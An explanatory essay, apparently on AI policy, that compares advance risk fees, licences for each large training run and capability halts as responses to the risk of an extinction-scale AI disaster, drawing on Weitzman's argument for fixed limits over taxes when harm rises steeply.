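After a disaster that killed nearly everyone, nobody could sue. Weil adds that a smaller catastrophe could also stop the courts from working. Trout notes that governments, like companies, could not pay for losses this large. A backstop for such losses would be an empty promise, so only measures that prevent the disaster have any value.

The founders of AI developers would die in such a disaster too, so they already have a strong reason to avoid it. But they may underestimate the odds, and they don't bear everyone else's losses. Charging developers in advance can address both problems, because the charge is based on outsiders' estimate of the danger and on all the lives that could be lost.

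A fee equal to the expected loss could be a routine cost or an effective ban, depending on a probability that nobody can measure. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing them, the fee would be $80 billion, which Anthropic could have paid once from what it held in June 2026. At 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. At 1 in 100 million, it would be $800 million, a modest expense for the largest developers.

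Direct regulation handles this ignorance differently.

| | Advance charge | Licence for each large run | Halt above a set level of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops a dangerous run | The developer decides it is too expensive | The regulator isn't satisfied that it is safe | The law forbids it |
| If nobody knows the odds | The developer pays a guess and may proceed | The run waits for better evidence | The run doesn't happen |
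| Can a rich developer proceed anyway? | Yes | No | No |
| Main danger of a mistake | The fee is too low | The regulator approves a dangerous model or delays a safe one | Everyone loses the benefits of safe models |

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when regulators are unsure how much compliance will cost, a fixed limit tends to work better than a tax if going slightly over the limit does much more harm. Extinction is the extreme case of such harm. A regulator can raise a river pollution fee the next year if it proves too low, but no one could correct the fee after a training run that killed everyone.

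Regulators who license models still need to know what makes them safe. Weil argues that, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability, nobody can yet write rules that would ensure the safety of systems more powerful than today's. A regulator that approved models by checking whether developers had followed current best practice could therefore approve a fatal one. The case for licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a training run is safe enough before it can go ahead.

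A halt can also do great harm if the danger was small. Trout and colleagues say that failing to develop very capable AI would have high costs, such as lost economic growth. A halt or a high fee in one country might also shift training to another. The political obstacles may be shrinking. Carpenter and colleagues report that after Anthropic announced Mythos, even people in Washington who usually oppose regulation began to consider approval before release.

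A legislature could use different tools for different dangers. It could let a regulator refuse any training run that independent experts think could credibly lead to a loss nobody could survive, and charge developers in advance for the risk of disasters that are survivable but too expensive to insure. The regulator would have to decide before each run which kind of danger it posed, and a developer should not be able to pay to have a run in the first category treated as one in the second.
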